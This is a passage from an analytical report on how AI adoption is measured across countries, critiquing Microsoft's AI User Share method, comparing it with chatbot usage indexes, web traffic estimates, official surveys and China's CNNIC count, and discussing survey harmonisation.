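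Blending pulls the estimates for countries with low opt-in rates towards the global average, lowering them where AI use is high and raising them where it is low. It also makes changes over time look smaller. If Gorland's raw share rose from 40% to 50% and the global average from 15% to 17%, the adjusted share would rise by six points instead of ten.

Misra and colleagues justify the blending partly by the risk of over-interpreting noisy data, but a low opt-in rate doesn't necessarily mean a small sample. In a country with 40 million Windows users, a 10% opt-in rate would still give Microsoft records from 4 million people, and random sampling error would be very small. The bigger danger is that people who refuse to share data may use AI more or less than those who agree, and blending in the global average doesn't correct that.

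The device factor lowers the estimates for countries where people share computers. Ten students who take turns on one machine in an internet café add one device to the count, while an office worker with a laptop and a tablet adds two. But the minimum factor of 0.1 raises the estimates for the countries with the fewest computers. In the Gorland example, the country with the fewest devices has 5 per 100 people, but the calculation treats 10% of its people as having one.

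The factor also makes each country's estimate depend on other countries. If the 90th percentile rose from 85 devices per 100 people to 105, Gorland's device factor would fall from 0.764 to 0.631 and its AI User Share from 37.6% to 31.7%, even though nothing in Gorland had changed. If Microsoft updates the factors each quarter, such changes would distort the trend.

Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI User Share and GDP per person, and present it as evidence that AI use is closely tied to economic strength. The two may well be closely tied, but some of the correlation comes from the device factor in the formula for AI User Share, because richer countries have more computers. Misra and colleagues could show how much by also reporting the correlation for the raw shares.

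The mobile step matters most in countries where most people go online by phone. If the desktop share is 5% and mobile traffic is three times desktop traffic, the estimate is 5 + 15 − 0.75, or about 19%. Most of that comes from phone use, which Microsoft has not observed directly. Traffic is also a doubtful guide to how many people use AI, since someone can watch videos on a phone for hours a day but open ChatGPT only at a desk.

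This step could also make AI use appear to fall when mobile traffic rises slightly. When a country's mobile ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Misra and colleagues replace it with that average. If the average is 2, the limit is 3.6. A country with a desktop share of 5% would then get an estimate of 21.6% if its ratio were 3.5, but 14.5% if its ratio were 3.7.

The independence assumption, by contrast, raises estimates most for countries where people use phones and computers about equally. If phone and computer users overlapped completely, Gorland's estimate of 37.6% would fall by nearly half, while the phone-heavy country's would fall only from 19% to 15%. Since computers are more common in rich countries, the assumption probably exaggerates their lead.

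### From 15.1% to 18.8% of the world

Microsoft has published four rounds of results. The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Most of the figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from a summary by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์, *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
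|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

IT之家 gives 70.1% for the Emirates in the second quarter of 2026, but that is probably the first-quarter figure repeated by mistake. A figure of 70.1% would mean the country's lead over Singapore had shrunk, but the press reported that it had grown.

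If each figure is an average for its period, world growth held steady in the last column at about a third of a point per month, up from a fifth of a point during 2025. The last rise is smaller, at one point rather than 1.5, because it covers less time. The 1.5-point rise is measured from a half-year to a quarter, and the midpoints of those periods are about four and a half months apart. The midpoints for the one-point rise are three months apart.

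The first column is less precise than its heading suggests. Its figures match those of Misra and colleagues, who averaged over data from as far back as late 2024. This makes little difference for most countries, but the share of AI users in China rose from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025. China's published figure for the period is 15.4%, well below the 20% it reached.

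Microsoft also slightly overstates the results in its own summaries. It writes in its report on 2025 that "roughly one in six people worldwide" use generative AI tools, but the underlying figure of 16.3% is the share of people aged 15 to 64, who make up about 65% of the world's population. If nobody younger or older used AI, the share of all people would be about one in nine.

Microsoft does not seem to have revised its method or its past figures. Its reports from January and May 2026 both refer readers to the 2025 paper, and the second repeats the late-2025 rates for the leading countries unchanged. Our World in Data, which updated its page in April 2026, lists the same 19 tools as the paper. However, Microsoft says in both reports that it adjusts for internet penetration, which doesn't appear in the published formula. This could be a loose description of the device and mobile steps, or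 an extra step that Microsoft hasn't explained.

Keeping the list of tools fixed avoids a series break, but if people move to a new chatbot that isn't on the list, the measured share will fall behind the true one.

### Zambia, Pakistan and people who are online

Misra and colleagues also divide each country's AI User Share by the share of its people who use the internet, to estimate how many internet users use AI. The figure rises from 12% of the working-age population to 34% of internet users in Zambia, and from 10% to 33% in Pakistan. In the 15 least connected countries with their own estimates, an average of 23% of internet users use AI, compared with 20% in the others. Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier in these countries is internet access, and that there is plenty of demand for AI.

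This is plausible, but the calculation magnifies errors. The figures imply that about 34% of Zambians are online, so each point of error in the national estimate becomes nearly three points in the estimate for people who are online. If the 12% is three points too high, the rate among people online is about 25%. In Norway, where almost everyone is online, the same error would stay at three points. National estimates also rely most on the minimum device factor and phone traffic in poor countries.

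Zambians who are already online are also likely to be richer and better educated than those who aren't. Misra and colleagues accept that newly connected people may take up AI more slowly, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the 34% to other Zambians as they get internet access.

For countries with too little data, Microsoft uses a regional average, which makes their connected rates meaningless. Uganda's is 66%, higher than Singapore's, because it is an East African average of 6.4% divided by Uganda's own very low rate of internet use. Of the 147 economies in the dataset, 36 have no estimate of their own. Nigeria is one of them, and its 8.7% is identical to the figures for Ghana, Niger and Burkina Faso. The dataset is therefore of little use for comparing West African countries, because Microsoft didn't measure most of the differences between them.

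Misra and colleagues check their results for poorer countries against Google searches for "ChatGPT". They name Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama as countries where relative interest is exceptionally high. Only Nepal, Pakistan and Panama support their argument, because their table shows that 12% of connected people in Sri Lanka and 16% in Peru use AI, both below the 20% average for better-connected countries.

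### China, Russia and Iran

Misra and colleagues acknowledge that limited data may make their early-2025 estimates incomplete for Russia (7.6%), Iran (9.6%) and parts of China (15.4% for the whole country).

The choice of tools adds to the uncertainty. The 19 tools include several from Russia and China, such as Alice, GigaChat and ERNIE Bot. They do not include Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China, so a person who used only Doubao would not count as an AI user. The omission may also help explain why Microsoft puts DeepSeek's market share in China at 89%.

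Errors in the estimate for China affect the world figure, because almost a fifth of the world's working-age people live there. If China's true rate were ten percentage points higher than the estimate, the world rate would be almost two points higher. That is about half the growth Microsoft has reported since early 2025.

In spring 2026 Microsoft listed Iran and Russia among the 15 economies where AI use had grown fastest since early 2025, by 31% and 25%. Its data on both countries is so limited that it is hard to tell growth in AI use from a change in who still sends records to Microsoft.

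### What chatbot makers publish

A chatbot company can measure directly how much people use its own product. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses country-level data from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside Microsoft's to test whether a country's mix of jobs predicts how much it uses AI.

The Anthropic Economic Index measures use of the company's AI model, Claude, per 100,000 working-age people. Murugan and colleagues use the release covering February 5 to 12, 2026. OpenAI's index, Signals, samples consumers' messages to ChatGPT and compares each country's share of those messages with its population. OpenAI publishes only each country's rank, and the ranks here are for all of 2025.

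Both indexes measure how much a country uses a product, not how many of its people use it, so neither is an adoption rate. A country where 100 programmers each send 1,000 messages looks the same in Signals as one of equal size where 10,000 people each send ten. One advantage of measuring use is that shared accounts don't distort it. A family of four sends as many messages on one ChatGPT account as it would on four. Counting accounts would count the family as one person, and someone with separate accounts for home and work as two.

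The measures also differ greatly in the size of the gaps they show between countries. Murugan and colleagues score each country by its mix of jobs, with higher scores where AI can speed up more of the work. The scores run from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. A score 0.10 higher is associated with 12 times as much Claude use per person, but with a Microsoft adoption rate only 19 percentage points higher. The fitted line for Claude implies about 300 times (12^2.3) as much use per person at the top of the range as at the bottom.

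Part of the reason must be that Claude is a single product with a particular group of users. According to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses estimates by the web analytics company Similarweb, Claude had 11.7% of visits to the seven largest chatbots' websites in October 2026, compared with 24.7% for Gemini and 56.6% for ChatGPT. A country could therefore rank low on Claude use because its people prefer Gemini.

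Even ChatGPT has become a weaker guide to overall AI use. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites has fallen as rivals have grown. If the share of a country's people who use AI rose from 30% to 36%, while the share of those users who use ChatGPT fell from 80% to 60%, the share of the population using ChatGPT would fall from 24% to 21.6%. OpenAI's records would then show a decline even though AI use in the country had grown by a fifth.

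Much AI use also happens through other companies' software. A lawyer who drafts contracts with a legal program built on an OpenAI model sends no consumer messages to ChatGPT, so her use does not appear in Signals. This kind of use is probably most common in countries with many large firms, so Signals would make those countries look further behind than they are.

American chatbots face restrictions in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, so their makers' records provide little information about AI use there. People can get around a block with a VPN, which routes their connection through another country, but they may then appear in that country's figures. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) assigned each user of Microsoft's chatbot to the country where most of their sessions took place. This rule is sensible for travellers, but it doesn't correct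 the location of someone in Minsk who always connects through a VPN in Frankfurt.

In the same study, Daepp and Slaughter classified conversations from 2024 by purpose and found that schoolwork was the main purpose for most users in two thirds of countries, and was especially common in low-income countries. A single week of data may fall in the holidays in one country and before exams in another, which could change their relative positions quite a lot. Quarterly figures partly reduce this problem, though usage may still look low in a quarter that includes the long school break.

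### Estimates from web traffic

Web analytics companies estimate visits to any website, so one company's data can cover competing chatbots. Liu and Wang at the World Bank used estimates from one of these companies, Semrush. According to Daepp and Slaughter, Liu and Wang found that less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024 came from low-income countries.

The low share of visits from low-income countries suggests that people in poorly connected countries use AI less than people elsewhere, even once they are online. Low-income countries have roughly 9% of the world's people, and about 27% of them use the internet, compared with about two thirds of people worldwide. These countries therefore have around 3.6% of the world's internet users (0.09 × 0.27 / 0.67). Since those users made under 1% of visits, they made, on average, fewer than 30% as many visits each as the average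 internet user worldwide.

Both findings could be right. The traffic data are about a year older, people who rarely visit AI sites can still count as users, and Microsoft's data have no separate estimate for most of the poorest countries. But if internet users in low-income countries do use AI less, better internet access will raise adoption more slowly than Misra and colleagues suggest.

Visits are an especially poor proxy for the number of users in small countries. When the World Bank ranked economies by ChatGPT traffic per internet user, Brunei, Suriname and St. Kitts and Nevis had the highest rates. Misra and colleagues suspect that a few heavy users caused this. In a country of 50,000 people, 50 users who each visit ChatGPT 20 times a day make 30,000 visits a month, or 0.6 per inhabitant.

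Growth in visits can mislead for the same reason. According to The Next Web, AI websites had 9.5 billion visits a month in the year to May 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. The number of users could have grown by 70%, or the same people could have come back more often.

The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* gets closer to an adoption rate. It uses Similarweb's estimates of how many different people visit the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites in a month, counts anyone who visits more than one site only once, and divides by the total population. It reports that in the countries it covers, which are the OECD's members and partners in an AI initiative called GPAI, people who use a smaller rival almost always use one of these three as well, so the three sites account for nearly everyone who visits a chatbot website.

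The average rate in these countries rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. Singapore had the highest rate, at 63%. The OECD divides by the whole population, including children and retired people, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Microsoft's 63.4% for the first quarter of 2026, which is a share of people aged 15 to 64. If three quarters of Singapore's people are in that age group and all the visitors came from it, the OECD's figure would correspond to 84% on Microsoft's scale.

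The trends are even further apart:

| | OECD, January 2025 to January 2026 | Microsoft, first half of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 36% to 63% | 58.6% to 63.4% |
| Japan | More than doubled | Up 34% |
| Türkiye | More than doubled | Up 30% |

The OECD's period is slightly longer, but that can't explain differences of this size. Perhaps most new users reached chatbots through their phone's browser, a kind of use that Similarweb tries to count and Microsoft only infers from desktop use. Or Similarweb's estimates may have drifted, since the make-up of its panel of internet users can change. A forecaster would need to know which explanation is right, because a rate that doubles every year and one that grows by a third lead to very different predictions.

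The OECD says its measure misses AI built into other software and may be unreliable for small countries. Its focus on websites also leaves out people who use only an app, and there could be many of them. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* cites Similarweb estimates of more than 550 million monthly users of the ChatGPT app and close to 500 million "device identities" on the ChatGPT website in August 2025. The total could range from about 550 million, if all the website's visitors also used the app, to over a billion, if none did. It could be lower than 550 million if people with both a phone and a tablet count twice, although OpenAI reports more users than Similarweb does.

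### Speed, coverage and commercial interest

Despite these problems, company records can show things that surveys miss. The best example is the jump in Chinese AI use after DeepSeek's release. Microsoft's data showed use rising over a few months, whereas an annual survey would have given one figure from before and one from after, with no way to link the rise to a particular product. Misra and colleagues think weekly or even daily tracking is possible where there is enough data. So far Microsoft publishes quarterly, and it released its results for the second quarter of 2026 on September 21, almost three months after the quarter ended.

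Records also avoid the errors that arise when people forget that they have used AI or are embarrassed to admit it. A student who uses ChatGPT but tells an interviewer that she never does still leaves a trace on her laptop. But records can also count things that nobody would call using AI. Someone who opens Copilot by accident and closes it straight away is counted as having visited one of the 19 tools.

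The companies that publish these figures have a commercial interest in them. Microsoft sells Copilot and cloud computing, and governments that want to climb its ranking are potential customers. *UAE Takes Top Spot in Microsoft AI Diffusion Rankings*, published by UAE Preferred, a site that promotes business ties between the Emirates and the US, mentions that Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to AI in the UAE. Microsoft's report on 2025 has a section praising the country's AI strategy. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from looking popular, and they choose which data to release.

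None of this is evidence that anyone has altered the numbers, and an American company has no obvious commercial reason to publish a ranking that puts the US 21st. Commercial interest is more likely to affect what companies publish and how they describe it, as with "one in six people worldwide".

The more practical problem is that outsiders can't check the estimates. Microsoft publishes its final country figures, but readers can't tell how much of France's 49.6% comes from French Windows users and how much from the global average or the mobile factor. Microsoft could fix this without revealing anything about individuals by publishing each country's opt-in rate, raw share, device ratio and mobile ratio. Researchers could then replace the independence assumption with survey data on how many people use AI on both phones and computers, and see which countries' positions change.

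## Do the different measures agree on which countries lead?

The measures of AI use have different flaws. An opt-in panel may attract people who like new software, while Microsoft collects telemetry from Windows computers and has to infer phone use. If two measures with unrelated flaws rank countries in the same order, the most likely reason is that people in the top countries really use AI more. Psychologists call this kind of agreement convergent validity.

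Agreement between measures is good evidence only if their flaws are unrelated. Two surveys that both miss people who don't realize they are using AI can agree and both be wrong, so agreement between a survey and usage records is stronger evidence. A high correlation also doesn't show that two measures give similar rates. If one measure always gave half the rate of another, their correlation would still be 1.

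### Agreement among surveys

Across the five EU countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, the share of workers using AI has a correlation of 0.99 with the share of firms using it. When they used worker rates from EU-ICT-HH instead, which let them include 33 countries, the correlation was 0.73. Their survey and EU-ICT-HH have a correlation of 0.88.

The 0.99 correlation is weak evidence of near-perfect agreement because it comes from only five countries. Its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to just under 1. The interval for the 33 countries runs from about 0.52 to 0.86, and is probably a better guide to how closely worker and firm surveys agree across Europe.

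Two measures can also correlate highly but differ widely for individual countries. The worker survey and EU-ICT-HH are within four points of each other for France, Sweden and the Netherlands, but they differ by 9.9 points for Germany and 12.5 for Italy. EU-ICT-HH probably understates AI use in Italy. Bick and colleagues cite an Italian survey from April 2024 in which 20.1% of people had used AI in the past month. A year later, EU-ICT-HH gave 19.9% for the past three months, even though the later date and the longer period should both have raised the figure.

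Henseke compared the European Working Conditions Survey with EU-ICT-Firm for 303 combinations of industry and country, such as Spanish construction, and found a correlation of 0.86. Bick and colleagues made a similar comparison using their own survey and found a correlation of 0.75. They argue that the patterns are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one survey's questions.

These correlations are good evidence that the surveys measure real differences in AI use, but weaker evidence that they agree on how countries compare, because much of the variation is between industries. In all seven countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, under 33% of hotel and restaurant workers use AI, compared with over 48% in information and communication. Two invented countries, Horland and Jorland, show how differences between industries can affect a correlation.

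| | Workers using AI | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Horland, hotels | 10% | 5% |
| Horland, software | 60% | 55% |
| Jorland, hotels | 5% | 10% |
| Jorland, software | 55% | 60% |

The correlation over the four rows is 0.98, even though in both industries the two surveys disagree about which country leads. Subtracting each industry's average from its figures before calculating the correlation would remove the differences between industries, so the result would reflect whether the surveys agree about countries. Neither Henseke nor Bick and colleagues report a correlation calculated this way.

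Henseke also notes that the levels of worker and firm adoption match. In 2024, 13.8% of employees in comparable EU organizations used AI, as did 13.5% of firms. But the two rates need not be equal, and they may match only because two opposing effects cancelled out. A firm counts as an adopter even if only one employee in 50 uses AI, which raises the firm rate relative to the worker rate, while the many small firms without AI lower it.

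### Correlations that mostly reflect income

Murugan and colleagues come closest to comparing the data that companies publish. They find that national income per person (on a logarithmic scale) explains 84% of the variation between countries in Claude use, 87% in OpenAI's ranking and 60% in Microsoft's adoption rates. They don't correlate the Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft figures with one another.

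We can use those percentages to calculate how strongly the three measures would correlate if income were all they had in common. Each measure's correlation with income is the square root of its percentage, and the correlation between two measures would be the product of their correlations with income. For Claude and Microsoft, this is √0.84 × √0.60 ≈ 0.71.

| Pair | Correlation if income is all they share |
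|---|---|
| Claude and ChatGPT | 0.86 |
| Claude and Microsoft | 0.71 |
| ChatGPT and Microsoft | 0.72 |

The figures are approximate because the three companies' data cover different sets of countries (114 for Anthropic, 88 for OpenAI and 106 for Microsoft). Still, a correlation of 0.7 between Claude use and Microsoft's rates across 100 countries would show almost nothing except that both are higher in rich countries such as Norway than in poor ones such as Niger.

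Murugan and colleagues' own results show the same problem. Their score for a country's mix of jobs predicts all three companies' figures well, but adding it to income and the share of people in white-collar jobs improves the predictions by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Bick and colleagues report that, across eight European countries, the share of firms using AI in 2025 has a correlation of 0.81 with a score for management quality in manufacturing, based on interviews from 2013 and 2014. That is higher than the 0.73 correlation between firms' AI use and workers' AI use, although it is based on far fewer countries. Good management may well help firms adopt AI, but the score predates ChatGPT by eight years, so it can't be a measure of AI use. A correlation of about 0.8 with firm adoption is therefore not enough to show that something measures AI use.

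The standard way to allow for income is a partial correlation:

partial correlation = (r − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Here r is the correlation between the two measures, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with income. If Claude use and Microsoft's rates had a correlation of 0.80, the partial correlation would be about 0.36. Among countries with the same income, the two measures would agree only modestly on which use more AI.

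A simpler check is to sort countries into narrow income bands and compare the rankings within each band. Outside researchers could do this now, because all three companies publish country figures or ranks. The test is demanding because true differences within a band are smaller, so measurement errors matter more. It also removes some real agreement, since richer countries probably do use more AI. But a forecaster who wants to know whether France is ahead of the US needs a measure that can rank rich countries against each other.

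### The US, France and Denmark

The seven countries in the worker survey are all rich, so comparing their rates with Microsoft's AI User Share is a small version of this test. The worker rates for Sweden, the Netherlands, Germany and France come from *Why is Europe falling behind the US on AI adoption at work?* (Desmarais, 2026), a Euronews report on the survey. The others come from Bick and colleagues. The survey and the AI User Share figures are both from the first quarter of 2026.

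| | Workers using AI for their job | Rank | AI User Share | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 43.0% | 1 | 31.3% | 5 |
| UK | 36.3% | 2 | 42.2% | 2 |
| Netherlands | 35.6% | 3= | 42.1% | 3 |
| Sweden | 35.6% | 3= | 36.1% | 4 |
| Germany | 31% | 5 | 31.1% | 6 |
| France | 28% | 6 | 47.8% | 1 |
| Italy | 25.6% | 7 | 30.2% | 7 |

The rank correlation depends on the difference between each country's two ranks (d) and the number of countries (n). Sweden and the Netherlands are tied in the worker survey, so each has a rank of 3.5.

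1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 42.5) / 336 ≈ 0.24

The rank correlation of 0.24 is no evidence of agreement, because with seven countries it would have to reach about 0.79 before chance became an unlikely explanation. But almost all the disagreement comes from the US and France. The other five countries are in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

The US leads France by 15 points in the worker survey but trails France by 16.5 points in Microsoft's data, a difference of more than 31 points. Sampling error in the survey is only about two points per country.

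Denmark was not in the worker survey, but it ranks high in official ones. More than 35% of Danish firms used AI in early 2025, among the highest rates in Europe. In EU-ICT-HH, 48% of individuals in Denmark used generative AI, the highest rate in the EU. Microsoft ranks Denmark only 22nd in the world, at 31.2%, just ahead of Poland at 31.0%, although fewer than 10% of Polish firms used AI.

Small changes in Microsoft's estimates would alter the ranks in this part of the table, where the US, Denmark, Germany and Poland are all within 0.3 points of one another. One more percentage point would have moved the US from 21st to 19th, and one less would have dropped it to 24th. But the conflict over Denmark is too large for close ranks to explain. Microsoft's estimate for Denmark in the second half of 2025 was 28.7%, almost 20 points below the rate Danes had reported to their statistical office a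 few months earlier.

### Possible explanations

Differences between work and personal use are much too small to explain the 31-point swing in the American and French results. The survey covers AI use at work, while Microsoft covers use for any purpose, so the survey would miss much of France's AI use if French workers used AI mostly at home. But Indeed Hiring Lab found that the gap between workers' personal and professional use ranges only from 3 points in Ireland to 13 in Germany. That variation could reorder countries with similar rates.

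The US also leads in use outside work. *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”* (Demirer, 2026) reports personal use by 61% of workers in the US and 43% to 55% in the European countries. Denmark also counts against this explanation, since EU-ICT-HH includes use for any purpose and still gives a far higher Danish rate than Microsoft does.

Microsoft also includes people without jobs, whom the worker survey leaves out, but this can't explain why its American figure is so much lower. If about 70% of Americans aged 15 to 64 are at work in a given week and 61% of them use AI in their own time, these workers alone make up 43% of the age group, well above Microsoft's 31.3%. The worker survey's online panel may overrepresent people who are keen on AI, but Pew, using a probability sample, found in February 2026 that 49% of American adults used chatbots.

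The French figure is easier to defend. If two thirds of French people aged 15 to 64 are at work and between 43% and 55% of those workers use AI privately, then between 33% and 57% of everyone else would have to use it for Microsoft's 47.8% to be right. That is possible, since the group includes students. Microsoft's estimate seems more likely to be too low for the US than far too high for France.

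The reference period probably doesn't explain the reversal either. Microsoft labels its series a three-month average, which suggests that it calculates a share for each month and averages the three shares. Someone who used AI once in the quarter would then count in only one month. This could make Microsoft's rates lower than a survey's, but it should lower the US rate less than France's, because American workers who use AI spend more of their time using it.

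Device scaling is harder to assess. The factor for computer ownership is unlikely to separate France and the US by much, because it can't exceed 1 and both countries have plenty of computers. The mobile adjustment could separate them more. If 20% of people in both countries used AI on a computer, France would need 1.74 times as much mobile traffic as desktop traffic to match Microsoft's figure, and the US only 0.71 times as much. That is a large difference between two rich countries. This is one of the few steps that outsiders can check, because StatCounter publishes traffic shares.

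If many Danes refuse to share their data with Microsoft, that could explain why its estimate for Denmark is low. Suppose that 30% of the Danish Windows users in Microsoft's data use AI, that Danes opt in to sharing data at a quarter of the global average rate, and that the global share of AI users is 15%. Blending the Danish share with the global average would lower it to about 19%. If mobile and desktop traffic were equal, the final estimate would be 34%, compared with 51% without blending.

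The same mechanism makes France's estimate harder to explain. If the French also opted in at a quarter of the average rate, about two thirds of the French users in the data would have to use AI for the estimate to reach 47.8%, again assuming equal traffic. Perhaps the French opt in more often than the Danes, or perhaps the few who do are unusually likely to use AI. Microsoft doesn't publish opt-in rates by country, so both explanations are guesses.

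Microsoft's method assumes that people with other computers use AI at the same rate as Windows users. If Mac owners use it more, the estimates will be too low wherever Macs are popular. Microsoft will also miss people who use AI mainly at work if many employers block diagnostic data on office computers. Either problem could lower the American figure, but these are guesses, and no one has published an estimate of either effect.

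On the evidence so far, the survey ranking is more believable for these three countries. France has a low rate in the worker survey and a relatively low one among firms. EU-ICT-HH comes within four points of the worker survey. Denmark is near the top in two official surveys with different respondents. In early 2025, only Sweden and Austria had a larger share of firms using AI in production than the US. These surveys share some flaws, such as missing AI use that people don't notice, but it is hard to see why they would favor Denmark over Poland or the US over France.

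### Microsoft and China's official count

The disagreement over China is even larger. Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of people aged 15 to 64, or about 150 million, used AI in the first half of 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that publishes the country's official internet statistics, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the whole population.

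CNNIC's figure covers people aged six and over, while Microsoft's covers those aged 15 to 64. But even if a fifth of CNNIC's users were outside Microsoft's age range, the rate within that range would be about 42%. Averaging over the half-year doesn't explain much of the gap either, because Microsoft's estimate peaked at only 20%.

Microsoft's 15% estimate for China looks much too low. Its list of tools leaves out Doubao, and Microsoft has to infer phone use in a country where many people go online mainly by phone. The true rate could also be well below CNNIC's 42%, which may include people who tried a chatbot once or who use AI features inside other apps. CNNIC is a state body and may also welcome a large number, given how much the Chinese government has promoted AI.

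The two sources agree more on the trend than on the number of users. CNNIC had counted 249 million users in December 2024, so its total roughly doubled in six months. Microsoft's estimate rose to two and a half times its earlier level after DeepSeek's release. A survey and usage records have very different flaws, so this is fairly strong evidence that AI use in China at least doubled in early 2025.

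If China's rate was really 42%, the world rate for early 2025 would rise from 15.1% to about 20%.

### The world total

Chatbot makers' user counts help check Microsoft's world figure. About 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so the 16.3% that Microsoft reported for the second half of 2025 implies about 870 million users. If Microsoft's rate for China was still about 15%, roughly 720 million of those users lived outside China.

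In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so ChatGPT alone seems to have had more users outside China in a week than Microsoft's estimate implies for all 19 tools. Google reported 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app the same month. Together, the two products would have had from about 800 million users, if all Gemini users also used ChatGPT, to 1.45 billion, if none did.

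Company counts can include the same person more than once, and they include teenagers under 15 and people over 64. If these groups and duplicates made up 15% of ChatGPT's total, 680 million people would remain. Microsoft's estimate would then imply that only about 40 million more people outside China used ChatGPT less than once a week or used only other chatbots. That is hard to believe, given how many people use Gemini.

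Estimates from web traffic were easier to reconcile with Microsoft's. Henseke cites an estimate of 500 million unique ChatGPT users in early 2024, and Microsoft's rate for early 2025 implies about 800 million users of all AI tools. But the 500 million may be too high, because traffic data can count one person's phone and laptop as two users.

If we reduce CNNIC's count for China by a fifth to adjust for age and add the 680 million, we get about 1.1 billion people, or a fifth of the world's working-age population in 2025. This total leaves out everyone outside China who used only Gemini, Claude or another rival to ChatGPT, and everyone who used ChatGPT less than weekly.

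## Can harmonisation methods make existing figures comparable?

Averaging cannot reconcile a source that puts the US 15 points ahead of France with another that puts it 16 points behind. Researchers have faced similar problems for decades when comparing unemployment, trust and political attitudes across countries. They either design surveys to be comparable before collecting data (ex-ante harmonisation) or adjust data from different surveys afterwards to make them comparable (ex-post harmonisation).

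### Agreeing on the questions in advance

The European Social Survey, which has studied attitudes across Europe since 2002, is a standard model of ex-ante harmonisation. Its designers write one source questionnaire in English. In each country, two translators work separately and then go through their versions with a reviewer. Someone with final say settles the remaining disagreements, and the team pretests the translation and records the reasons for its decisions.

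A literal translation of a survey question can change who says yes. English speakers distinguish "Do you use AI for your job?" from "Are you using AI for your job?", but French normally uses one present tense for both. A French worker who is trying out a chatbot this week may have less reason to say no than an English speaker asked the first question. Reviewers might notice this, and cognitive interviews like Gallup's would show how respondents read the question.

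Eurostat's approach is looser. EU law fixes the variables that each country must deliver, and Eurostat writes a model questionnaire for national offices to translate and adapt. *Measuring how people use AI* (Attwenger, 2024) explains why adding new topics takes so long. Eurostat starts planning two years ahead, and it had almost finished preparing the 2024 household survey when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI questions had to wait until 2025. The law also caps the whole survey at 139 variables, so AI got only three questions. The first EU-wide results came out three years after ChatGPT's release.

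*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1864* (2026) requires every country to interview people aged 16 to 74 in the second quarter of 2027 and report whether they used "any generative artificial intelligence (AI) tools" in the last three months. Countries must also record whether each interview took place in person, by telephone or online. Researchers with access to the data could then check whether people report more AI use when interviewed online.

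Even these rules leave room for differences. The official reference period is the first quarter of 2027, but someone interviewed in late June will probably think of April to June when asked about the last three months. In Finland, where the rate rose by 17 points in a year, interviewing two months later could add almost three points. The 2027 variable also omits the 2025 question's mention of creating content. If national questionnaires omit it too, people who only ask chatbots for facts may start to count as users, which would cause a break in the series.

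Eurostat keeps a core of questions stable and updates others each year. For AI, Attwenger accepts that keeping the questions current will mean shorter time series.

### Where the international standards stand

In 2021, AI had no official statistical definition. *AI Measurement in ICT Usage Surveys* (Ek and Montagnier, 2021) reviewed the questions about AI that seven countries and two international organizations asked firms. Eurostat had found the proposed definitions too complicated and had spread its 2020 questions about AI among those on robots, big data and other topics. Ek and Montagnier called for agreed definitions and a shared collection of rigorous questions.

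Statisticians have since made more progress on principles than on question wording. In September 2025, the ITU's expert group accepted its subgroup's recommendations for household surveys, although members worried about making long questionnaires longer. The group asked the subgroup to propose sets of questions and to assess whether AI could join the core indicators. The subgroup submitted its next report, ITU's *EGH subgroup on measuring the use of AI through household surveys* (2026), in August 2026 for the expert group's September meeting. By then the European Commission had fixed the 2027 variables for EU-ICT-HH, so the survey could not adopt a new international question before 2028.

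Work on business surveys has a similar timetable. The UN Task Team on Digitalization's *Work to date and plans for future measurement* (2025) proposed a model set of questions for firms about the types of AI they use, how intensively they use them, and their investment and skills. The team planned to agree on the final version by December 2025 and perhaps test it that winter.

The UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, also collects statistics on firms' use of technology. Its core indicators were last revised about ten years ago and still include the share of businesses with an intranet. *Updating the core indicators on ICT use by businesses* (Fondeur Gil, 2025) proposed a review that might add AI, with a first report due in December 2026 and another to the UN in 2028. But only a minority of countries produce such statistics, so even a good standard question about AI would leave most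 countries unmeasured.

A new standard cannot change the answers that people and firms have already given, so anyone who wants a trend from 2023 onwards needs ex-post harmonisation.

### Recoding to a shared definition

The simplest ex-post method is to recode each survey to the narrowest definition they all share. This requires answers detailed enough to identify which respondents meet that definition. It also assumes that respondents would have answered a direct question about the narrower use in the same way.

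Recoding survey answers can make some existing figures comparable. In ITU's comparison of household questions, Austria asks people whether they have ever used AI tools to generate content, and then how often they did so in the last three months. Researchers can therefore match the EU-ICT-HH definition by counting only people who did so in those three months.

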